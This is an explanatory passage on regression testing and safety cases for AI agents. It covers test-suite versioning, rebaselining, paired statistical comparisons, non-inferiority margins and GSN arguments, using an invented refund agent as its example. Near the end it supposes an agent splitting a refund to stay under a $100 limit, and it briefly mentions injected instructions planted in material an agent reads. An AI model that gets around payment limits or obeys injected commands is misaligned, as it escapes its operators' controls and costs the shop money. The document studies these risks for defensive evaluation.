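One task in the set asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some agents start by installing many data science packages, and if the memory limit is tight, the trial runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore rewards economical agents, while a loose one rewards agents that make good use of whatever they have. Either could be reasonable to test, but the two scores measure somewhat different abilities.

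The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported faults in existing software. Across 227 problems with ten trials each, giving agents five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic attributes the difference to SWE-bench's lighter demands. A refund agent needs even less memory, so adding more would probably have almost no effect on the invented shop's results. Time limits might matter more, because a hosted model can respond slowly at busy hours. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably for this reason, but did not measure by how much. It suggests running tests at several times on several days.

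Anthropic recommends recording two limits for each task: the amount of resources it is guaranteed and the amount at which the server stops it. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent most crashes, but not so wide that it raises scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, an upper limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. Anthropic also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until the configurations are known to match.

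The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used this method to set new time limits for version 4.0, giving every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time, but Sonnet 5 still sometimes did, and it also reached its output length cap. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers think a higher output cap might have helped, but they had not switched it on, so Sonnet 5's score also depends on that choice.

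### Numbering versions of a test suite

Test suites need version numbers because people keep finding faults in them. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and compared 19 agents on the two versions. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means the same order). Someone choosing the best agent could have used either version, but a developer who compared a new agent's score on 2.1 with an old agent's score on 2.0 might have credited the new agent with up to 12 points that came from the repairs.

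EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used evaluation tool. According to its guide *Your First Task*, developers put a version number such as 1.0 in each task's configuration file. When they make a breaking change, they raise the number and add an entry to the task's changelog. The guide does not define a breaking change.

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework. Under its *Task Versioning* policy, each task has a version number and letter, such as 3-D. Developers raise the number after any edit that could make the same model's results no longer comparable, such as a change to the dataset, prompt or scoring logic, or a bug fix that affects results. They advance the letter when an edit changes how people start the task, for instance by renaming a setting. A move from 3-D to 4-D therefore calls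 for a new baseline, but a move from 3-D to 3-E does not.

The package version is a poor substitute for these task versions. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* allows fixes to scorers and dataset loading even in a patch release, the smallest kind of version update. A developer who recorded only the package version would have to search the changelog to see whether an update affected a particular task.

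Terminal-Bench now has a three-part version number that shows how much work a change creates. The first part goes up when the maintainers change anything the agent encounters, such as the tasks, prompts, data, tools or resource limits, and developers then have to rerun the agent to replace old results. The second part goes up when the maintainers change only the graders, so developers can regrade stored trials without running the agent again. The third part goes up for edits such as better documentation, which leave old results valid. The first part went up in version 4.0 because the maintainers had removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resource limits.

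Under this scheme, the invented shop started a new major version of its suite when it added EX-061 and its companion case. The shop stored its results case by case, so if nothing else has changed, it can keep the results for the original 200 cases, add the five trials of EX-061 it has already run on version 1.0, and run only the companion case.

### Why HLE-Diamond needs its own baseline

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests.

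The names HLE and HLE-Diamond are so similar that someone could mistakenly plot both scores on one line. Artificial Analysis ran the original HLE with its 2,158 text-only questions, whereas 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions include an image. A model that cannot accept images receives only the text of those 272 questions and is still graded on all 1,000. Its score could therefore fall even if it answered every text question as well as before. Artificial Analysis describes the two sets of scores as "not directly comparable". It gives the same warning about its version of GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, and the version run by the test's creator, Surge AI. The two companies use the same tasks but different judge models, and they supply the documents in different forms.

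Adding a fixed correction to old scores does not make them comparable with new ones, because models do not all shift by the same amount. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge models for three tests in its index and updated a fourth test. Most models moved by less than a point on the overall index, but one gained 2.7. If a model has not been measured on the new version, it is more accurate to record the score as missing than to estimate it. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a public gallery of models, keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the index in separate fields, and enters "N/A" for a model with no published 5.0 score even if it has an older one.

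### Rebaselining step by step

Rebaselining means testing the old system again under the new test conditions, so that its results can be compared with the new system's. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example using MLE-bench, a set of machine learning tasks. In the example, GPT-4o produces a valid submission 90.9% of the time on version 3 of the task, and GPT-5 does so 95.5% of the time on version 4. The developers had lengthened the time limit between the two runs, which could have raised GPT-5's score.

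A developer can fix the comparison by running the old model on the new suite or the new model on the old suite. Rerunning GPT-4o on version 4 gives 92.0%, which narrows the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5. Running GPT-5 on version 3 gives 94.0%, for a gap of 3.1. These figures are illustrative, and with standard errors of roughly 4 to 7 points, none of the gaps would be convincing. Rerunning the old model is usually better if the new suite will stay in use, since future candidates will need that baseline too. Using the old suite takes fewer runs when there are many old systems and only one new one.

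In the invented example, the shop wants to replace the judge model that checks the agent's explanations. It would go through these steps:

1. Keep the original record unchanged. The 960 successes remain the result for suite version 1 with the old judge.
2. Work out what the change affects. A new judge alone requires regrading. A new tool, prompt or test case would require new trials.
3. Check that the old setup still works by rerunning a sample of test cases with version 1.0 and the old judge. If those results have moved, something other than the planned change is affecting them, and the developers need to find it first.
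4. Regrade all 1,000 stored trials with the new judge. It passes 940 of them, down from 960.
5. Read the trials on which the judges disagree. All 20 are cases where a refund was due and the agent paid the right amount but explained it badly. The developers agree with the new judge. If they had not, they would have corrected its instructions and regraded again.
6. Store the 940 as a second record, linked to the first, with the reason for the change.
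7. Run the candidate under the new conditions, and compare it with the second record.

Suppose the candidate succeeds in 950 of 1,000 trials. It appears to be one percentage point worse than the original 96%, but one point better than the correct baseline of 94%. Either difference could be noise, but a shop that used the original figure would start by investigating an apparent decline instead of an apparent gain. The evidence about wrongful payments stays at six in 300 because code, not the new judge, checks the payments.

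If the developers changed the judge and the agent together and skipped the regrading, they would save perhaps an afternoon. But they could not tell how much of any difference in the results came from each change, unless they had kept the transcripts and could go back to step 4.

### When the old model has gone or changed

All of this assumes that the old system still runs. If it depends on a model hosted by another company, that company may withdraw the model. When the company announces a withdrawal date, the most useful response is to collect results while the old model is still available. The invented shop would run version 1.0 on its current suite, with more than the usual five trials where the safety case depends on the result, and run the replacement model on the same cases in the same week. It could also write any test cases it had been putting off, because it can't test the old model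 after that date.

After the old model is withdrawn, the shop can still run the new model on the old suite. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to return to an earlier version of a task. But the old version number may not be enough, because environments drift as the outside software they depend on changes, as Buchanan and colleagues observed. The saved environment image protects against much of this drift. If the old judge was also a hosted model, it may be gone too, in which case the shop can give the old and new transcripts to the same new judge. The shop has to leave out any test cases the old model never attempted, because it can't get old results for them.

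A model change is harder to handle when the provider gives no notice, because the shop first has to detect it. If the provider offers dated snapshots, using one reduces the risk, since a general model name may later point to a newer version. The shop can also rerun a fixed set of test cases every week while keeping its own setup unchanged. A drop in one week's results may only reflect slow servers or chance, so the shop should repeat the run at other times of day before concluding that the model has changed.

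The judge model needs a separate check, since an unannounced change to it would also move the scores. The shop can keep a few dozen old transcripts that people have already graded and have the judge grade them again each week. The transcripts never change, so a lasting shift in the verdicts suggests that the judge has changed. If the judge is steady but the weekly scores have moved, the likely causes are the agent's model and the infrastructure around it.

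Once the shop is fairly sure that the agent's model has changed, it should run the full suite on the new model, as it would for any release candidate, and compare the results with the last record from before the change. Somebody else has already released the new model, so the shop may not be able to restore the old one if the new one does worse. A developer who needs that option can choose a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and keep a copy. The developer can then rerun the old system for as long as the hardware and software to run it are available, but also takes on the work of running the model.

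## Deciding whether a new version is worse

Two runs of the same agent rarely produce the same score, so a new version that scores slightly below its baseline may not be worse. Developers need a way to tell a real drop from chance, and a rule for how large a drop they will accept.

In the invented example, the shop's suite has grown to 400 test cases, many of them harder than the original 200. The current version of the agent, 1.1, includes the repaired refund tool, and the candidate is version 1.1 with a friendlier prompt. Each version attempts every case once. Version 1.1 passes 368 cases (92%) and the candidate passes 360 (90%).

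### Counting the cases that changed

Both versions took the same cases, so the shop can compare them case by case:

| Invented example | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 passes | 348 | 20 (lost) |
| Version 1.1 fails | 12 (gained) | 20 |

Give each case a score of −1 if the candidate lost it, +1 if the candidate gained it, and 0 if nothing changed. With b cases lost and c gained out of n, the average score is the difference between the two pass rates:

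difference = (c − b) / n

The squared scores are 1 for every changed case and 0 for the rest, so their average is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the square of the average score gives the variance, (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average, is the square root of the variance divided by n:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the invented shop, the difference is (12 − 20)/400, or −2 percentage points, and the standard error is √(32 − 64/400)/400, or 1.41 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that difference, from about −4.8 to +0.8 points. If the shop repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference.

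Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this method for language models, treating the test cases as a random sample from all the cases someone could have written. Pairing the results reduces noise because two versions tend to find the same cases hard. In general, the variance of a difference between scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the scores rise and fall together. If the shop had tested the two versions on separate sets of 400 cases, the covariance would be zero and the standard error about 2.0 points. It would need roughly twice as many cases to match the precision of the paired test. Pairing costs nothing extra as long as the shop has stored its results by case.

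*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of the same comparison, based on McNemar's 1947 test. It ignores the unchanged cases and checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than a fair coin would be likely to produce. A fair coin tossed 32 times gives 20 or more heads about 11% of the time, so the shop's result could plausibly be due to chance. The exact test is safer for small groups of cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases.

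The number of changed cases is a poor measure of harm by itself. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of models on up to 25,282 questions. Running the same model again changed 1.3% of verdicts. Two ways of compressing one model changed 8.7% and 9.0% of verdicts. The first produced nearly equal gains and losses, but the second lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

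### Repeated trials and related cases

With one trial per case, some of the 32 changes in the shop's results are probably just luck. Miller separates two sources of chance: which cases happen to be in the suite, and how the agent happens to respond to each. More trials reduce only the luck in the responses. With K trials per case for each version, the variance of the difference is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

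where ω² is how much the true difference between the versions varies from case to case, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of repeated trials at the same case. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 cuts the smallest difference that the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even unlimited trials would leave it at about 6.6, because the suite still has only 198 questions.

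How much repetition helps depends on which source of noise is larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in the responses was usually the larger source. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated trials reduces it to between 2 and 4.

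Small differences still take many runs to detect, and halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for a set of 500 coding tasks, in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs still varied with the temperature set to zero. Lowering the temperature to zero also cut one coding agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A developer that tested at zero and released at 0.6 would therefore not be measuring the performance its customers get.

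A team that runs each case several times should average the trials for each case before calculating the standard error, because 400 cases with five trials each are still 400 observations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares two configurations on five tasks, with three runs of each, and correctly analyses the results as five paired observations instead of 15. One configuration led by 0.054 on average, but its advantage of 0.300 on a single task accounted for more than the whole lead.

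Related cases cause a similar problem. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. To correct for this, Miller uses a clustered standard error, which multiplies together the deviations from the mean score for each pair of related cases and adds the products to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

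Suppose the invented shop's 400 cases were 200 requests in two wordings each, and both wordings always had the same result. The shop would have lost 10 of the 200 requests and gained 6. The difference would still be −2 points, but the interval would widen to between −5.9 and +1.9. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a small model that learns from tasks it sets itself, accounts for this in its release check by counting each family of related items once.

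### Why "no significant drop" is a weak release test

The shop's interval includes zero, so the drop is not statistically significant, and many teams would release the candidate on that basis. One argument Lee and colleagues suggest for an updated system's safety case is that tests show "no statistically significant degradation" from the earlier version. But the interval also includes a loss of 4.8 points, which the shop might find unacceptable.

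The rule also gives a team that wants its candidate released a reason to test it as little as possible, because a smaller test has a wider interval, which is more likely to include zero. If a candidate truly loses 6% of cases and gains 2%, for a drop of 4 points, a test for a significant drop would miss it about 18% of the time with 400 cases and about 70% of the time with 100.

Non-inferiority testing, which is common in medicine, reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the tester declares a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss. The candidate passes only if the whole interval lies above that loss. If the invented shop's margin is 3 points, the candidate does not pass, because the interval's lower limit is −4.8, which is below −3. The shop has shown neither that the candidate is worse nor that it is good enough. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression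 testing of agents, gives such results a separate verdict, "inconclusive". The shop can then run more cases or keep version 1.1. Under this rule, the candidate that was truly 4 points worse would pass about 0.4% of the time with 400 cases and 1% with 100.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared the two rules in a simulation. They divided the test into 32 groups of 512 cases and made the candidate 2.2 points worse in one group, against a margin of 2 points. A rule that released any candidate without a detected harm released this one in 99.7% of trials, while an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. A loss this close to the margin is about as hard to detect as a violation can be, so the 99.7% is close to a worst case.

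The stricter rule also rejects good candidates when data are scarce. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues further trained a small network that recognises handwritten digits, which raised its average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. They then proposed candidates partway between the old and new networks. Every candidate failed the test because the researchers had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit to certify it with.

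### Choosing the margin and sample size beforehand

The margin should depend on how much harm a drop in score would do. For the invented shop, a 3-point drop means 30 more failed conversations in every 1,000, if live requests resemble the suite. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses a 2-point margin chosen before the data were examined, and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, about 16 of its 542 tasks. Its smallest gain from moving to a larger model was 5.2 points.

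Margins in medicine can be wider. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial with a margin of 8 points, in which children with pneumonia were given less of an antibiotic. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the trial showed non-inferiority. A margin of 8 points may be reasonable when a treatment has a benefit that offsets some loss, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many refunds an agent may get wrong.

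Once the shop has a margin, it can estimate how many cases it needs. If the two versions are equally good, the approximate number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / m²

where f is the share of cases that change and m is the margin. The 1.96 corresponds to the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. The shop saw 32 changes in 400 cases, so f is 0.08:

| Margin (invented example) | Cases needed |
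|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 |
| 3 points | 700 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 6,300 |

With its 400 cases, the shop would approve an equally good candidate only about 56% of the time. If the candidate is truly 1 point worse, which a 3-point margin allows, the shop needs about 1,600 cases because the true loss is only 2 points below the margin.

Testing every scenario separately is far more expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in one scenario takes about 100 trials. For 50 scenarios, that is 5,000 agent runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 a run. The shop's refund conversations should cost much less to run, and the shop mostly needs results for groups of cases rather than a separate result for each one.

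Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping cases whose results never change. In ten runs of one model on 12,032 questions, 5,604 had the same result every time. When the researchers later compressed the model, most of the changes in results were among the remaining questions. This is a sensible way to look for small losses, but it would remove most of a regression suite's cases. The shop would also have to recalculate its margin, because the same number of lost cases is a larger share of a smaller suite.

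Developers can also reduce human grading by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. However, checking an ordinary test after every new case and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms, as does repeatedly checking live data. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a test that stays valid whenever the developer stops. It classifies an update as improved, worsened or changed by less than a stated tolerance. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and uses each newly graded case to bet against a hypothesis, such as that the update is no worse than the tolerance allows. If the hypothesis is true, the stake is not expected to grow, so a large gain is strong evidence against it. For a 5% error rate, the test rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 40. A judge model helps choose which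 cases people should grade. In the paper's experiments, this method needed fewer human grades in total than the alternatives.

Small permitted losses can add up over several releases. Five successive releases that each score 3 points below their predecessor would leave the agent 15 points worse without breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference, or setting a budget for the total loss. A team that keeps its old baselines can add a fixed reference with little extra work, by comparing each candidate with an older release as well as the previous one.

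### Failures too rare for a comparison

Some failures are so rare that neither version is likely to produce one across 400 cases. Even a candidate that pays a customer twice in 0.5% of conversations has a 13% chance of never doing so in 400 independent trials.

The useful question in such cases is how high the failure rate could be, given that the test found no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

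(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 400 trials produce no failures, the upper bound is 0.75%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if its plan allows for one. Zhang and colleagues had no harmful releases in 4,000 simulated trials of one of their methods, and gave an upper limit of 0.092%. This is slightly higher than the rule of three's 0.075% because they used a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end.

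The trials have to be independent, and running 60 requests 50 times each is a poor substitute for running 3,000 different requests. This also affects the shop's claim that its agent pays out on fewer than 5 in 100 excluded requests. Version 1.0 failed 6 of 300 trials. If those trials were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.9%, which supports the claim. But the trials came from only 60 requests. If each request always had the same result, the shop would have only 60 independent observations, and even a perfect record would leave the bound at about 5%. The effective number of observations is between 60 and 300. Across the whole suite, the 40 failed trials were spread over 32 cases, which suggests that most failures were isolated and the effective number is closer to 300. Testing more excluded requests would settle this better than repeating the same ones.

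### Several measures at once

Teams usually look at more than one score. Suppose the invented shop compares ten independent measures, such as correct refunds, clear explanations and response time, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten, so each test raises an alarm only on stronger evidence.

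That is reasonable for a team deciding which alarms to investigate, but harmful if the team releases any version that raises no alarm. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the rule that released a candidate unless harm was detected let the bad candidate through 92.7% of the time with one group of cases and 99.7% of the time with 32 groups, partly because the correction made each alarm harder to trigger.

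A rule that requires non-inferiority on every measure needs no correction for the number of tests. An unacceptable candidate is worse than the baseline by more than the margin on at least one measure, and it must pass the test on that measure to be released. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a candidate, an unacceptable one will be released at most 5% of the time. But good candidates must also pass every test, and one with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass them all only 35% of the time. Developers should therefore choose a few measures that matter for release and give each enough test cases for a good candidate to be likely to pass.

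Testing many candidates requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated searches through 100 harmful candidates, releasing any that passed an ordinary 5% test. They released a harmful one in 97.5% of searches. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Repeatedly adjusting an agent to the same suite causes a related problem, overfitting, in which the agent improves on those cases but not elsewhere.

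### Cases that an average should not cover

In an average, gains can cancel losses. If EX-061, the duplicate refund, were among the 20 cases the candidate lost, 12 better answers elsewhere would not make up for it. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats improvements to an agent as software releases, therefore examines the individual cases that went from pass to fail as well as the overall rate. Reading 20 conversations takes an hour or two and often reveals more about the candidate than a narrower interval would.

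For the most serious failures, a team can set a requirement that a new version must meet regardless of its average score. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes that developers write checks before building the feature the checks protect. One such check is "zero injected instructions cause a real action", where an injected instruction is a command that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. All the checks run on every change, and a single failure blocks the change.

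This rule is stricter than it looks when the agent's behaviour varies. If the shop marks 30 cases as critical and runs each five times, a candidate that handles them correctly 99% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing all 150 trials. The shop may well want that strictness for duplicate payments. But rerunning a failed candidate until it passes would defeat the rule's purpose, so the shop has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. Ordinary code is usually the better protection where it can prevent the failure, as the repaired refund tool does, and conventional software tests can check it.

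### The tender-evaluation case

Lee and colleagues published a worked safety case that depends on this kind of comparison. In a government pilot, an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who independently score suppliers' bids. Bids have no definitively correct score, so the researchers compared the new arrangement with the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8%. The researchers concluded that the new process was no worse and slightly better, and that the government could safely adopt it.

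A difference of 0.2 points in 200 tenders is less than half a tender, which is too small to support "slightly better". If the two kinds of pair disagreed about entirely different tenders, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. The interval would be narrower if they disagreed about some of the same tenders, but the published figures omit the case-by-case counts needed to calculate by how much.

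The 5% threshold is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the difference between the two arrangements, but they compare it with 2.8%, which is the inconsistency rate with AI. The evidence is strong under one interpretation and marginal under the other.

A 5-point limit on the difference is easy to satisfy, since even the wide interval above ends at +3.1. But it would allow inconsistency to rise from 3.0% to 8.0%, which is hard to describe as "no worse". A 5% limit on the rate is more demanding, and 200 tenders are barely enough to test it. A rate of 2.8% corresponds to five or six inconsistent tenders, for which the exact one-sided 95% upper bounds are 5.2% and 5.8%, both above the limit. The normal approximation gives 4.7%, just below it. Lee and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, and report 95% confidence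 that the rate is below 5%. With so few inconsistent tenders, that conclusion could depend on the choice of method. If each tender contributed several scores, the researchers had more data than these calculations assume, though scores from the same tender would be related.

A margin of 2 points on the difference would have kept the two readings close together, since it allows inconsistency to rise from 3.0% to about 5%. By the formula above, testing against this margin would take about 1,100 tenders if the disagreements did not overlap. The test would still measure agreement rather than correctness, since two reviewers who make the same mistake agree. The safety case makes the broader claim that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. Lee and colleagues also measured fairness and the quality of the reviewers' justifications but published no figures for either.

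## The safety case as a versioned argument

A comparison with the baseline can show that a candidate is no worse than the version it would replace, but not that either version is safe enough to use. Concluding that a version is safe enough requires other premises, such as that the test requests resemble real ones, and a change to the system can undermine any of them. A safety case puts the premises, results and reasoning in one document, so developers can trace what a change affects.

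### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues build safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot connect to outside databases". Evidence is a test result, document or other record that people can check. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, if correct, justifies the claim.

Safety case writers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example from a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why evidence of that kind would be enough. Lee and colleagues cite what appears to be the same template as a good example of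 explicit reasoning, so even specialists disagree about how much a writer has to spell out.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes its elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Authors can attach contexts, assumptions and justifications to goals and strategies, and they mark a branch as "undeveloped" if they have not yet argued for it. The notation has only two kinds of link. "Supported by" leads from a goal down towards its evidence, and "in context of" connects a goal to the conditions under which it should hold.

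### A small safety case for the refund agent

The invented shop writes a safety case for version 1.1 of its agent, which has the repaired refund tool. As a GSN tree, it looks like this:

- Goal: Version 1.1 is safe enough to answer the shop's customers and pay refunds of up to $100.
  - Context: written conversations in English, the model snapshot of 12 January 2026, prompt revision 14 and refund tool version 2.
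  - Strategy: consider each way in which the agent could pay money wrongly or withhold money that the shop owes.
    - Goal (wrongful payments): The agent pays out on fewer than 5 in 100 of the refund requests that the policy excludes.
      - Solutions: excluded-request trials and customer sample.
    - Goal (large refunds): A member of staff handles every refund over $100.
      - Solution: payment-limit tests.
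    - Goal (overpayment): The agent never refunds more than an item's price.
      - Solutions: item-price tests and EX-061 trials.
    - Goal (refunds due): The agent pays at least 8 in 10 of the refunds that are due.
      - Solution: refund-due trials.

Each solution points to a stored result:

| Evidence (invented example) | Stored result | Tests | Version tested | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
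| Excluded-request trials | Payment on 1 of 120 requests | Suite version 3 | Agent 1.1 | model, prompt, refund tool, returns policy |
| Customer sample | 480 of 500 live requests match a type of request in the suite | Suite version 3 | Agent 1.1, in live use | customers, suite |
| Payment-limit tests | All 50 attempts to pay more than $100 rejected | Tool tests, version 2 | Refund tool 2 | refund tool |
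| Item-price tests | All 30 attempts to exceed an item's price rejected | Tool tests, version 2 | Refund tool 2 | refund tool |
| EX-061 trials | 5 of 5 passed | Suite version 2 | Agent 1.1 | model, prompt, refund tool, judge model |
| Refund-due trials | 176 of 200 passed | Suite version 3 | Agent 1.1 | model, prompt, refund tool, returns policy, judge model |

One wrongful payment in 120 different test requests puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3.9%, below the 5% that the claim allows. But the bound applies to live use only if the test requests resemble what customers ask, so the shop also compared its suite with 500 real requests.

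Two of the claims, on large refunds and on overpayment, depend mainly on ordinary code in the refund tool. The other two depend on how the model behaves. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish claims that a system is safe because something outside the model restricts it from claims that it is safe because the model itself is unable or unwilling to do harm. They count a filter that blocks requests as an outside control, even though the customer may see the same refusal as when the model itself declines. The distinction is a rough guide to which claims a new model will put in doubt.

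According to Wei and colleagues, GSN has no built-in way to trace a solution to the underlying file because engineers first used it for paper documents that referred to other documents by name. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, an international standard, adds fields for an item's location and format, and rules for checking it. The invented shop gets much of the same benefit by keeping its table and results in the same repository.

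### Searching an argument for invalid evidence

The tags in the table follow a method from *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, from the Fraunhofer research institutes and Siemens, worked on a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera and machine learning to brake in an emergency. The vehicle may be safe in one factory but not in another with narrower corridors or faster traffic. The researchers' baseline consists of the deployed system, its safety case in GSN, and the document or test result behind each piece of evidence.

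Cheng and colleagues give every piece of evidence and every assumption a set of tags, and try to turn each into a measurement or formula that a computer can evaluate. One claim in their example is that if the vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there, this is a nuisance and not a danger. The claim holds only if whatever is behind the vehicle keeps its distance. In simplified form:

if d(t) ≥ b at all times, and the vehicle brakes for a non-existent object at time t, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T

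Here d is the distance to the follower, b is the follower's maximum braking distance, and T is the longest time the vehicle needs to stop. The tags include "rear agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". If a new factory used heavier carts that took longer to stop, an engineer could search for "braking distance", find this formula, enter the new value of b and check whether the carts still kept far enough back.

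If the search shows that all the evidence is still valid, the engineers update the figures in the safety case and close the task, although Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence has become invalid, they try to restore it, for example by collecting more data. Some changes don't fit the existing argument. For example, a vehicle that switches from detecting objects to labeling every region of the image makes different kinds of mistakes, so people have to rework the argument itself.

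Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that displays the tree and colours invalid evidence red. This shows that the idea can be implemented, but they did not measure how often a search misses affected evidence or how much time it saves. A search can only find evidence that someone has tagged correctly. Tagging the evidence that depends on a language model is probably harder than tagging the evidence that depends on a braking distance, because the model influences almost everything the agent does.

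### Replacing the refund agent's model

Suppose the provider announces that it will withdraw the January snapshot. The invented shop prepares a candidate, version 2.0, which uses a newer model and is otherwise unchanged. The developers search the safety case for the tag "model":

| Evidence (invented example) | Does it apply to version 2.0? | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded-request trials | No | Rerun the 120 test cases |
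| Customer sample | Yes | Take a new sample after release, in case customers ask different things |
| Payment-limit tests | Yes | Keep |
| Item-price tests | Yes | Keep |
| EX-061 trials | No | Run five new trials |
| Refund-due trials | No | Rerun the 200 test cases |

The old trials are still a correct record of version 1.1, and the shop keeps them in case it has to go back to that version, but they don't support claims about version 2.0. The developers follow the links upward and find that the claims about wrongful payments and refunds due have lost their support. The main claim that the agent is safe enough to use depends on them, so it has lost its support too. The overpayment claim has lost one of its two pieces of evidence, but the tests of the refund tool still support it.

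Developers can also use the safety case to work out what results the new version needs. Version 2.0 can pay on at most one of the 120 excluded requests. If it paid on two, the upper bound would be just over 5%, and the evidence would not support the shop's claim. A candidate could pass a non-inferiority test on the whole suite and still exceed this limit.

The search doesn't justify skipping the 80 test cases in suite version 3 where the agent should hand the customer to staff. The claim that staff handle every refund over $100 rests only on the payment-limit tests, which checked single payments. A more resourceful model might refund a $150 coat in two payments of $75. The refund tool would accept both, because neither is over $100 and together they don't exceed the coat's price. The payment-limit result would still be correct, but the claim would be false. The claim depends on each refund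 being a single payment, and nobody had written that assumption down because version 1.1 never split a refund.

So the developers need to run the full suite on a new model, whatever the tags indicate. The search still helps them work out which claims the new results must support, and it can save more work when the change is small. If the shop replaced only the judge model, a search would return the EX-061 and refund-due trials, and the developers would have to regrade only those.

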